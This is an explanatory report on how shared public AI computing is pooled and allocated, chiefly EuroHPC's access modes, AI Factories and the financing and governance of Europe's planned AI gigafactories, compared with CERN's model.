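# Shared public computing for AI: how EuroHPC, the US, India and others allocate it, and what that means for verification and safety

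## What is shared public compute, and how does CERN pool a machine?

Shared public compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) that several funders pay for together, or that one government gathers, and that many outside users draw on under common rules. "Compute" means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. The users are university researchers, start-ups and public bodies that cannot afford enough chips of their own. The EU and its partner states run such a pool, called EuroHPC. The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and India has the IndiaAI Mission. Britain, Canada and California run smaller programmes.

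Governments set up these programmes to support research and industry, but they also matter for AI safety. A public body that runs the machines can see who uses them and for what, which might help verify that AI developers keep to agreed rules. But cheap access for many users may spread dangerous abilities that few people had before.

### Why universities and small firms run short of chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using a huge body of text or images. This work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of training text. A small model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion fragments of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs roughly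 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so one chip would take three and a half days. If the model and the text were each a hundred times larger, training would take ten thousand times as many operations, or 95 years on one chip and five weeks on a thousand. At a rent of, say, three dollars per chip per hour, that larger run would cost $2.5 million.

Researchers also try many versions of a model before they settle on one. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Data centers have grown too. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest that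 November was a site Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

Universities operate far below this scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting more. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia. Median spending on computing research at American research universities was $6.1 million in states that get extra help from a federal programme to compete for research money, and $14.9 million in other states, according to the same paper. The $2.5 million training run above would cost about two fifths of the smaller sum. *Institutional Research Computing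 Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian research institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or roughly one for every three users.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Universities and start-ups can rent from the same companies, but cost limits how many chips they can use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, so they use smaller and weaker models. Start-ups without wealthy investors face the same costs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats unequal access to compute as a main cause of the gap between those who can do AI research and development and those who cannot.

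It is harder to say how much good research goes undone for lack of chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but this is weak evidence that four are enough. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and when the researchers surveyed authors, 46% of those whose papers gave one had used more than they reported. The typical academic also has four GPUs, so the median may reflect the shortage. Papers that used more computing power drew more citations, but rich institutions have other advantages too, and *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using papers from leading language-processing conferences. The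 clearest difference in the 2025 study was that pre-training, which means building a model from scratch, took significantly more chips than adapting or running an existing model, so the case for a shared pool is strongest for pre-training.

### The units

All the programmes hand out computing in much the same units.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Processing power for AI, and the chips that supply it | Four GPUs at a time, for a typical academic in 2024 |
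| FLOP | One arithmetic operation; the total measures the size of a training run | An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ a second in a number format common in training |
| GPU-hour | One AI chip used for one hour | Four chips running for a week use 672 GPU-hours |
| H100-equivalent | Capacity converted into the number of H100 chips with the same performance | One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 |
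| Allocation | A grant of computing time to a named project for a fixed period | 10,000 GPU-hours over six months keep slightly more than two chips busy day and night |
| Access time | The share of a machine's hours that a funder controls and can give to users | Half of a 1,000-chip machine comes to about 4.4 million GPU-hours a year |

A GPU-hour on an old chip provides much less computation than one on a new chip, so analysts convert to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Both figures come from the manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can differ, so two machines with the same rating may take different amounts of time to finish the same job.

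### Four ways to build a pool

In the first type, states buy a machine together. The EU and participating countries jointly fund EuroHPC's supercomputers and divide the access time. A national or regional computing centre houses and runs each machine.

The American type, NAIRR, is a broker. The National Science Foundation, a public body, matches researchers with time on federally funded computers and with resources that companies donate. NAIRR does not own a single large machine for them to share.

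In India, private cloud companies own and run the chips, and the government pays part of the price when an approved user rents time on them.

In the fourth type, public buyers commit to purchasing computing time before a facility is built. The EU plans to do this for its AI gigafactories, each with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents and mostly private financing, so that investors can count on a customer.

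### How CERN shares its accelerators

Politicians and scientists looking for a precedent for pooled AI computing usually name CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. Twelve European states founded the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva in 1954 because none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" use CERN's name more often than they adopt its rules, which are quite specific.

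CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires every member state to help pay for building and running the laboratory. The Council, made up of the member states, sets the scale of payments every three years according to each country's average net national income. It can cap a state's share and lower the payment for a country with a low income per head. A state that joins later pays an extra sum towards the existing machines, which reduces what the others owe.

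CERN's 25 member states owe about 1,232 million Swiss francs between them for 2026. Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%. Some of the money returns to members as orders for their industries, and members watch how much. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget and classes any member with a result below 1 as "poorly balanced".

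Each member state has one vote in the Council, although Germany contributes about 120 times as much as Estonia. The four largest contributors (Italy is the fourth) supply 58% of the members' money and hold four of the 25 votes. A simple majority settles most matters, but the budget needs two thirds of the states voting, a new programme of activities needs two thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. A state whose arrears exceed two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception. Each country sends two delegates, one for the government and one for its scientists, and in practice, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, the Council aims for near unanimity. The large contributors also have influence because any member may give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year.

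Article II of the Convention confines CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN is to have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It has since built on this duty by requiring all its research results to be free for anyone to read (open access). The European Physical Society's *CERN announces new open data policy in support of open science* describes a newer policy on releasing experimental data. Under the Convention, however, member states may withhold information if they consider that sharing it would harm their security. Politics has also affected CERN despite the ban on military work. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

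Physicists who want to run an experiment send a proposal to one of several scientific committees. By then, according to CERN's *Experiment Committees*, the project's cost and its needs for machine time, equipment and staff must have been assessed. The committee makes a recommendation, then a separate Research Board decides and sets the accelerator schedules. A team that is approved pays nothing for the beam. Under the general conditions of CERN (2008), which the laboratory has since revised, CERN also provides free floor space, offices and some central computing. The visiting universities pay their own people and build, bring and maintain the detectors. So the treaty money pays for the shared machine, but users pay much of the cost of using it.

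This follows a wider custom in physics. In *The IUPAP Guidelines* (Europhysics News, 1996), the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics recommended that large facilities choose experiments on scientific merit, technical feasibility, the team's capability and the resources available, regardless of the team's nationality. Facilities should not normally charge users for running costs. The guidelines allow an exception for proprietary research, whose results the users do not intend to publish promptly.

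Even so, teams want more beam time than CERN can provide. Hartbrich (2025), who was seeking test time for ePIC, a detector for a planned American collider, reported in *CERN Beams 2026* that outside experiments could request at most two weeks on CERN's Proton Synchrotron accelerator and one week on its larger successor, the Super Proton Synchrotron. Requests for the larger machine were already 20% above the previous year's, while its running time had fallen by about a third. Teams that missed out must wait until the end of 2027 for the next call for requests, which will cover beams in 2028, according to CERN's *Minutes of the PS &amp; SPS User Meeting* (2026).

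### Where the comparison with AI computing breaks

The economic argument for CERN carries over reasonably well to AI. Progress in particle physics came to depend on the size of the accelerator, and the fixed costs became daunting for any one country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds the value of the CERN analogy in joint investment in expensive infrastructure. The problem of choosing among too many applicants also carries over. If a committee counts the capability of the team, strong teams tend to win. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of America's shared national computers between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, even though access was free.

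Other parts of the analogy fail because a particle accelerator, unlike a cluster of chips, works only as a whole. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. Chatham House notes that GPUs are modular, so a new institution could expand much faster. GPUs are also easy to divide among countries. A country that pays for a fifth of an AI supercomputer can ask for a fifth of its hours and give them to its own researchers and firms, whereas paying for a fifth of CERN gets it a vote, and its physicists must compete with everybody else's.

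CERN's ban on military work is fairly easy to keep because a proton beam is of little use to anyone but scientists. By contrast, the same AI chips can run a climate model, a sales chatbot or a tool for breaking into computer networks, and the operator can't tell which from the hardware. To exclude military work as CERN does, the operator of a shared AI pool has to check the pool's users and their projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed jointly with allies, is a closer parallel for the most advanced AI than any civilian science project. That comparison seems right for a joint effort to build the most capable models, but much too strong for a scheme that lends eight GPUs to a doctoral student.

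AI pools also differ from CERN in admitting start-ups that intend to sell what they make and would rather not share the details. CERN sells no product and its users publish, so it rarely has to ask who will profit from a week of beam. The physicists' guidelines would let a facility charge commercial users, but each AI programme has to decide for itself how to treat them. A physicist whom CERN turns down may have nowhere else to go, whereas an AI company with enough money can rent the same chips elsewhere. A public pool therefore has less power over its users than CERN has, and the least over rich ones.

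AI supercomputers differ from CERN's accelerators most sharply in how quickly they become outdated. CERN's oldest accelerators have served physicists for decades. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, but by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Old chips keep working for several years, but competing machines keep growing. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and stood at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. At that pace, a public machine that matched the record when it opened would be an eighth of the leader's size 21 months later. States that co-own a supercomputer still have the old chips as it ages, while a government that subsidises rented time can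 move its users to newer ones when the contracts end. A public buyer that commits years ahead has to decide at the start which generation of chips it will get.

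## How does EuroHPC decide who uses its supercomputers and AI Factories?

EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, is an EU body based in Luxembourg. The EU founded it in 2018, and it has run its own affairs since 2020. Three EU programmes give it about €3.1 billion (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*), and the participating countries add their own money.

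EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the main decisions. Its members are the European Commission, the participating states (37 of them in March 2026, some outside the EU) and three private members. The board chooses where machines go, sets the rules for using the EU's share of them and approves the largest awards of computing time.

### Who owns the machines and their hours

Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), the EU pays up to 35% of the cost of buying and running mid-range machines, which EuroHPC and the host country own jointly. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half. The EU's share of access time matches its share of the cost, and the host country gets the rest. If several countries host a machine, they divide the remaining time among themselves.

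By Wood's figures, the most powerful machines, in the "exascale" programme, cost €567.8 million to buy, and the EU paid exactly half. Mid-range machines and upgrades cost €153.1 million, of which the EU paid 35%. So EuroHPC's calls for proposals cover between about a third and a half of each machine's capacity. A Czech researcher who wants time on Karolina, a supercomputer in Ostrava, can apply to EuroHPC, which has 35% of the capacity, or to the national grant calls, which cover the rest. EuroHPC's share is the part that works like CERN's beam time, since a team from a country with no machine can compete for it.

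Most of EuroHPC's early machines ran simulations of the weather, molecules or aircraft. In June 2024 the EU's member governments widened EuroHPC's job to include AI, through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024). The amendment created AI Factories, which each combine a supercomputer suited to AI with a data centre, support staff and training. EuroHPC owns the new AI supercomputers outright, and the EU pays up to half of their purchase and running costs. After at least five years, EuroHPC may transfer a machine to its host, sell it or scrap it. The amendment also requires dedicated access for start-ups and SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) and a single contact point for users at each site, and it restricts use to "trustworthy and ethical" AI.

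EuroHPC has since chosen 19 AI Factories and 13 "Antennas", national support offices whose users work remotely on another country's machine. The hardware has come more slowly. *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026) listed six factories that were offering older supercomputers while they waited for new ones, and ten more whose new systems had yet to arrive. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, the board approved the winning bid for LUMI-AI, Finland's new machine, in August 2026, and in November it approved launching a call for tenders for the machine in Poznań, Poland. EuroHPC had selected the Poznań site more than a year before.

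### The ways in

EuroHPC offers its part of the hours through several "access modes". These were the terms of the main ones in 2026:

| Mode | Who may apply | Size | Duration | Who reviews | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups, SMEs and newcomers from industry | Small | 1 to 3 months | EuroHPC checks eligibility and technical fit | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and SMEs that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | As for Playground, without a competition | 4 working days |
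| Large Scale | Industry | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Technical reviewers, then an expert panel | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Academics, public bodies, and firms in EU-funded research | Fixed amount | 6 months | Technical reviewers, then expert peers | Up to 1 month after a cut-off date |
| Regular | Academics, public bodies and firms | Large | 12 months | Expert peers; the board approves | 4 months |
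| Extreme Scale | Academics, public bodies and firms | Very large | 12 months | Expert peers; the board approves | 6 months |

Two more modes, Benchmark and Development, give out small amounts for testing and improving code.

EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the simplest procedure. The applicant submits a short form requesting a single machine and gets access if the project is eligible and technically feasible. EuroHPC reviews applications in the order they arrive and does not compare them. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a similar procedure for users who need more computing time and less support.

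Large Scale applicants have two cut-off dates a month. EuroHPC's peer-review office organises a technical check and an expert assessment of each application. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lets companies skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue if they have won an award in the accelerator challenges of the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, published on a grant-search site, copies the terms of the official call. These allow a single project up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, but cap the time available on that machine at 339,000 GPU-hours a month. The two figures conflict, because twelve months at the cap come to about 4.1 million GPU-hours.

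Researchers mostly use the AI for Science mode, which has six cut-off dates a year. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), experts judge each proposal on its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan, but awards then follow the order of arrival. An earlier AI mode scored each of the three criteria out of five (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least three points on each and ten in total, and those that passed received time until the hours ran out. Such a rule makes decisions quick and spares reviewers from ranking a medical model against a legal one, but when hours are scarce, a proposal with fifteen points may get nothing because one with ten arrived first.

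The Regular and Extreme Scale modes work more like CERN's selection of experiments. *EuroHPC JU Access Calls*, by Karasek, describes two stages of review. Computing centre staff and other technical reviewers first check that the project can run, then panels of scientists, with outside reviewers, judge its merit. PRACE, an older partnership of European computing centres, ran this process until EuroHPC took it over at the end of 2022. The Governing Board approves the final list. IT4Innovations, the centre that runs Karolina, gives a deadline of 30 March for Regular applications, and the Board published its approval of one round of Regular awards on 27 July 2026, which fits a four-month review.

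A few users bypass these modes. The board can reserve time for projects it considers strategic for the EU. In October 2026 it endorsed two more years for Destination Earth, a programme that builds detailed computer models of the planet. The EU can also request immediate access in an emergency, or for cases it considers essential to its security and defence.

### How much goes to AI companies

The Access Policy caps AI use. In 2025, the three access modes for industry could take up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of access time, and AI for Science could take up to 25%. That left at least 45% for other work, mainly simulation.

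The 30% ceiling on industrial use applies only to the EU's share of a machine's hours. Where the EU holds half the hours, the ceiling is 15% of the total, and on a mid-range machine it is about 10%. The monthly cap on MareNostrum 5 is similarly low, at 339,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run about 460 chips continuously, or roughly a tenth of the 4,480 in its GPU section. Host countries may give start-ups more from their own share.

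Under the 2021 regulation, commercial users pay market prices and together may use no more than 20% of the EU's time on any machine. The board must monitor how much time each country and each type of user receives, and it can adjust those shares.

### Who pays, who qualifies and what users owe

Most users pay nothing. The regulation gives free computing time to universities and other public bodies, to companies doing research under the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe programmes, and to SMEs working on their own innovations. A large company outside an EU research project has to pay. These access modes don't provide cash, so a start-up still needs money for staff and data.

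Eligibility depends on where the user is established and on the age of the machine. Supercomputers from EuroHPC's first years are open to users from the EU and from countries that had joined Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research programme. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 17 such places outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia. For machines that EuroHPC acquired after 2020, users from outside the EU must come from a country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. The board may also admit international organisations and users from anywhere else if it finds that this serves the EU's interests.

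In return, users agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in publications, to contribute to events that spread their results, and to send a report when the allocation ends. Large Scale projects also file a progress report. The regulation also requires users to practise open science by sharing what they learn, but it exempts SMEs working on private innovations, so a start-up can train a model on a public machine for free without having to share it.

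### From a first test to a large award

Suppose a ten-person company in Tallinn wants to train a language model for northern European languages, with 8 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of training text. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 100,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The founders have never used more than a few GPUs rented from a cloud company.

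They might begin with Estonia's national competence centre, one of more than 30 offices that help newcomers to supercomputing and refer them to an AI Factory. On Monday 7 September 2026 they apply for Playground access, and by Wednesday they can log in. They spend a month getting their code to run on many chips at once and measuring its speed. Fast Lane would give them up to 50,000 GPU-hours for a medium-sized trial, but they already have the measurements they need, so they go straight to Large Scale.

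MareNostrum 5 has chips of the H100's generation, but in 2026 the Large Scale call carried a notice that MareNostrum and the GPU section of LUMI, in Finland, were closed to new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand". So the company picks Leonardo, near Bologna. Most of Leonardo's chips are roughly a third as fast, which raises the training run to 300,000 GPU-hours. The founders ask for 600,000 over six months, to leave room for experiments and failed runs. That would keep about 137 chips running continuously.

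They submit before the cut-off on 15 October. Reviewers check that the code can use so many chips and that the project deserves them. If all goes well, the answer comes by 29 October, less than eight weeks after the first form. Renting equivalent time on H100s at three dollars an hour would have cost about $600,000.

If the reviewers reject the proposal, the next cut-off is two weeks later. If they accept it, the company gets its hours, files its reports and owns a trained model in the spring. It can't then use Leonardo to serve paying customers on the same terms, since commercial use is a paid service, so it would probably move the model to a private cloud.

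### Demand and use

EuroHPC has awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since its first machine opened in 2021, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). A node is one server, which on the GPU machines usually holds four chips. The average project received about 62,000 node-hours, equivalent to running seven servers for a year. EuroHPC gave the same totals in October 2025 and January 2026, so they probably understate use by now. The totals combine simulation and AI projects.

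The totals exclude rejected applications, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The evidence that demand exceeds supply is indirect: the two closed machines, a similar warning about limited availability on the AI for Science call, and a reference to "ever-growing demand" in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). Wood reported 350 applications to one call of FFplus, an EU scheme that pays small firms to try out supercomputing, but those firms wanted money as well as machine time. Free computing would attract a queue at almost any scale, so full machines do not show how much the people waiting value the computing time.

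Some of the largest early awards to companies came through the AI Grand Challenge, a contest that EuroHPC and the Commission launched in 2023. Four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. The AI Factories are meant to reach many more firms. Barcelona's expects up to 2,000 users by 2027, according to BSC AI Factory (2025).

### Are AI Factories any use to companies?

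In the most detailed outside assessment, *The European Union's AI Factories*, Lemke and Schneider (2025) examined the first thirteen factories for interface, a European technology think tank. They concluded that the factories suit researchers who train medium-sized models, and that companies will mostly use them to try out ideas or adapt existing models. They do not expect the factories to drive commercial AI across Europe.

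Lemke and Schneider's case is partly about scale and flexibility. JUPITER in Germany, EuroHPC's largest machine, has about 24,000 advanced chips, while xAI's Colossus in Memphis was built with 200,000, and EuroHPC's chips are also used for simulations. A private cloud customer can pay for more capacity the same day, but a EuroHPC user whose project grows has to apply again, and no allocation lasts longer than a year. Lemke and Schneider also see a gap for companies that outgrow an AI Factory but may still be far too small for one of the planned gigafactories.

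They also found that universities and research organisations are the core members of most of the consortia that run the factories. Only slightly more than half of the thirteen had a partner that was from the private sector or whose role was to support the private sector. Three offered links to investors or other funders. Nine claimed to serve at least five industries, which the researchers took as a sign of general-purpose computing with little connection to local business. Stuttgart's HammerHAI, which concentrates on engineering and manufacturing, was the exception.

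The argument about flexibility is hard to dispute, since it follows from the access rules. The argument about consortia is weaker. A university can run a machine that start-ups like, and Lemke and Schneider studied the factories' partners and plans before most of the new machines existed. A list of partners doesn't show how many firms will apply or what they will build. Records of who received computing hours, and which of them later sold a product, would be better evidence.

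On speed, EuroHPC points to its industrial access modes, which it designed for start-ups and for which it promises a decision in days. It also points out that small firms get free help from engineers along with the chips. Users can send complaints and requests through a forum, whose independent coordination group meets every month and passes them to EuroHPC. EuroHPC also measures itself by science, which its five-year review puts first. The review highlights a simulation of the whole Earth system at a resolution of about one kilometre, which ran on JUPITER and won the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. According to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), the new AI Factories will increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

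The EU's governments largely agree with interface on the size of models. Their January 2026 regulation describes even the most advanced AI Factories as able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and gives this as a reason to build gigafactories. The regulation also lets member states lend spare hours from their own part of the factories to EuroHPC, primarily for start-ups and SMEs. Lending is voluntary and doesn't count towards a country's financial contribution.

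## How will Europe's AI gigafactories be paid for and governed?

Private companies will pay for most of each AI gigafactory under Regulation 2026/150, which the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026. The regulation defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle the whole life of very large AI models, from development to serving large numbers of users.

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids to build as many as seven AI gigafactories. The specifications in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) put the cost at at least €4–5 billion each, seven to nine times the purchase price of one of EuroHPC's exascale machines.

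### Two sizes, built in two phases

The call has two lots, one for medium and one for large facilities, and every facility grows in two phases.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per facility, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
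| EU money per facility, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Money from participating states | At least as much as the EU | At least as much as the EU |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

EuroHPC used JUPITER, its largest machine, as the reference for size, and the phase 2 minimums are about three and four times JUPITER's size. In phase 1, a medium gigafactory need only be about as big as JUPITER is now. It reaches full size in phase 2, for which the EU has not secured the money. The current EU budget, which ends in 2027, provides €1 billion for phase 1. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, not yet adopted, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. Even so, bidders must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, and they have twelve months to reach it once the money arrives.

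The number of physical chips may be much smaller than the table suggests, because bidders will install newer models than the H100. For a chip that has no preset score, EuroHPC calculates a speed *P* in each number format:

P = 1 / ( 1 / (I × BW / f) + 1 / C )

*C* is the number of operations per second the chip can sustain, and *BW* is how fast it can fetch data from memory. *I* is the number of operations per byte fetched, which ranges from 0.125 for 32-bit numbers to 1 for 4-bit numbers. *f* is a constant, 0.001, that allows for data the chip reuses without fetching it again. Slow arithmetic or slow memory lowers the score. EuroHPC then takes a weighted sum over the number formats and divides it by the H100's result.

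The 4-bit formats account for 22.5% of the weight, and the H100 scores zero in them. Suppose a new chip has twice the H100's speed and memory bandwidth, and does 4-bit floating-point arithmetic at twice its own 8-bit speed. It would count as about 2.8 H100s, so about 27,000 of these chips would meet the 75,000 minimum. Under Epoch AI's method, which compares only 8-bit speed, the same facility would count as about 54,000 H100s.

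### Buying time instead of machines

The regulation lets the EU support a gigafactory in two ways. It can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time worth up to the same amount. The July call uses the second option, so EuroHPC will be a customer of the gigafactories instead of owning the supercomputer as it does at AI Factories.

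A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies must find the site, power and chips for a gigafactory, and pay to build and run it. It must start operating the facility within 18 months of signing the contract. EuroHPC and the participating states then make regular payments for five years, at prices the consortium set in its bid. Because these payments start only once the facility is operating, the public buyers pay nothing if it never opens. The consortium can show its lenders a long contract with a customer that is unlikely to go bankrupt. EuroHPC calls the public buyers an "anchor customer". According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), their commitment should help attract more than €20 billion of private investment.

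The drawback is that the public buyers own nothing at the end. If EuroHPC had bought part of the equipment and later handed it to the consortium, the EU would have received computing time equal to the equipment's remaining value. Buyers of computing time also risk paying for ageing chips, because phase 1 payments run for five years from the day the first chips start work. The call addresses this mainly in phase 2, when a given amount of computing should cost no more than in phase 1. EuroHPC will adjust prices for inflation and improvements in chips.

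The public buyers will get services as well as raw GPU-hours. In the first contract, half of their computing time at a medium facility and 40% at a large one goes to ready-made services, such as AI models that the gigafactory hosts for public administrations and small firms. The rest is for researchers and developers who build or adapt their own models. Training a very large model needs many chips at once, but the consortium only has to provide that many "on a best-efforts basis", because its commercial customers will be using the same machines.

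### What the public money buys

The regulation makes public computing time proportional to public funding. If the EU commits the full 17% and the states match it, together they cover 34% of the equipment cost. On the simplest reading, they would get about a third of the hours and the consortium would sell the rest. States that want more hours can pay more, within the EU's rules on state aid.

Under the purchase model, the public share of computing time is probably less than a third, because the hourly price has to cover electricity, buildings, staff, interest and profit as well as chips. A large gigafactory in phase 1 might have 40,000 H100-equivalents and receive €200 million from the EU and €200 million from the states. The EU would pay its full €200 million only if the computing equipment cost at least €1.18 billion. Over five years the facility could supply about 1.75 billion GPU-hours.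 For €400 million to buy 34% of those hours, the price would have to be only €0.67 an hour.

At a price of, say, €2 an hour, they would get 200 million GPU-hours, or 11% of the total. That would keep about 4,600 H100-equivalents running continuously, roughly the number of chips in MareNostrum 5's GPU section. The consortium could sell the remaining 89%. EuroHPC expects large volume discounts, so the public share could be higher, but at any likely price most of the machine's computing time will be commercial.

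The 17% cap also makes it doubtful that the EU will spend all the money in the table. A large gigafactory could receive up to €1 billion from the EU over both phases, but only if its computing equipment cost €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate for an entire facility. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, the seven gigafactories together would need €29.4 billion of computing equipment. The whole programme is usually put at €30 billion, with €20 billion from private companies and €10 billion from the EU and national governments. Spending €29.4 billion of that on equipment would leave almost nothing for land, buildings and power. The EU will therefore pay less than €5 billion unless the gigafactories cost much more than €30 billion.

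The €30 billion also combines private money, which investors have to supply before the facility opens, with €10 billion of public money, which arrives as income over the following years. The consortium must borrow or raise enough to cover the gap until the public money arrives. Only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

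### Who controls a gigafactory

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, with members from the European Commission and from the states that help fund it. The consortium runs the business, but under Article 12b(18) of the regulation it needs the body's prior approval for:

- any access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
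- a substantial change in the gigafactory's legal or financial structure or its control, such as a new ultimate owner, a move of critical assets out of the EU or a major refinancing;
- a significant change in its strategic purpose.

The body will also monitor who uses the facility and how the operator screens them, but it can only suggest improvements on these matters. A European company that rents ten thousand chips to train a model does not need the body's approval. A separate body, EuroHPC's Governing Board, chooses the winning consortia and sets the conditions for using the EU's share of the computing hours.

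Every consortium must have a coordinator that leads the project and signs the contract. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU and be owned by Europeans. EuroHPC will consider more than who holds the majority of shares, because veto rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial or financial dependence can also count as foreign control. If a company from an ineligible country takes over a member of the consortium, EuroHPC may have to end the contract.

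The other members can come from more than 60 countries and territories, including the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The facility must be in an EU country. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must carry out critical operations inside the EU, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical work to companies established outside it.

By 31 January each year, the hosting entity must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time in the previous year. Participating states include their own audit requirements in their agreements with EuroHPC. The yearly report does not have to cover commercial hours. If the EU buys half of an 11% public share, the report will describe the use of about 5.5% of the gigafactory's computing time.

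The rules for using the EU's share largely follow those for EuroHPC's newer supercomputers, so public bodies, companies in EU-funded research and SMEs pay nothing. Time is also free for scale-ups (fast-growing young companies) working on their own innovations, and for companies with a Seal of Excellence, a quality label for proposals to Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. The board may give free time to projects that build open AI models, and it must reserve some capacity for EU-funded research. Including scale-ups partly addresses Lemke and Schneider's worry about companies that outgrow an AI Factory, but how much it helps will depend on how many hours the EU can afford.

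### Will American cloud companies fill the machines?

Gigafactories are supposed to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece by a group that works on public digital infrastructure, argues that the way the EU is paying for them may undermine that goal.

Public purchases will cover only part of a gigafactory's capacity, so the consortium needs other large customers. Bidders have to show that such customers exist, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, but the customers needn't be European. Few companies have enough demand to fill a facility of this size, and Open Future expects them to include the American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Data centre operators in Europe already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those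 contracts pay back the investment faster, according to a Commission analysis cited by Open Future.

The tender specifications allow for this outcome because they let anchor customers, including global cloud companies, keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it. The sovereignty conditions may not cover those services. Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys an AI service from an American cloud company that rents a tenth of a French gigafactory. The building, power supply and basic running of the machines would be under European control. EU data protection law would still apply to the hospital's records, but the gigafactory's rules on keeping data in the EU might not.

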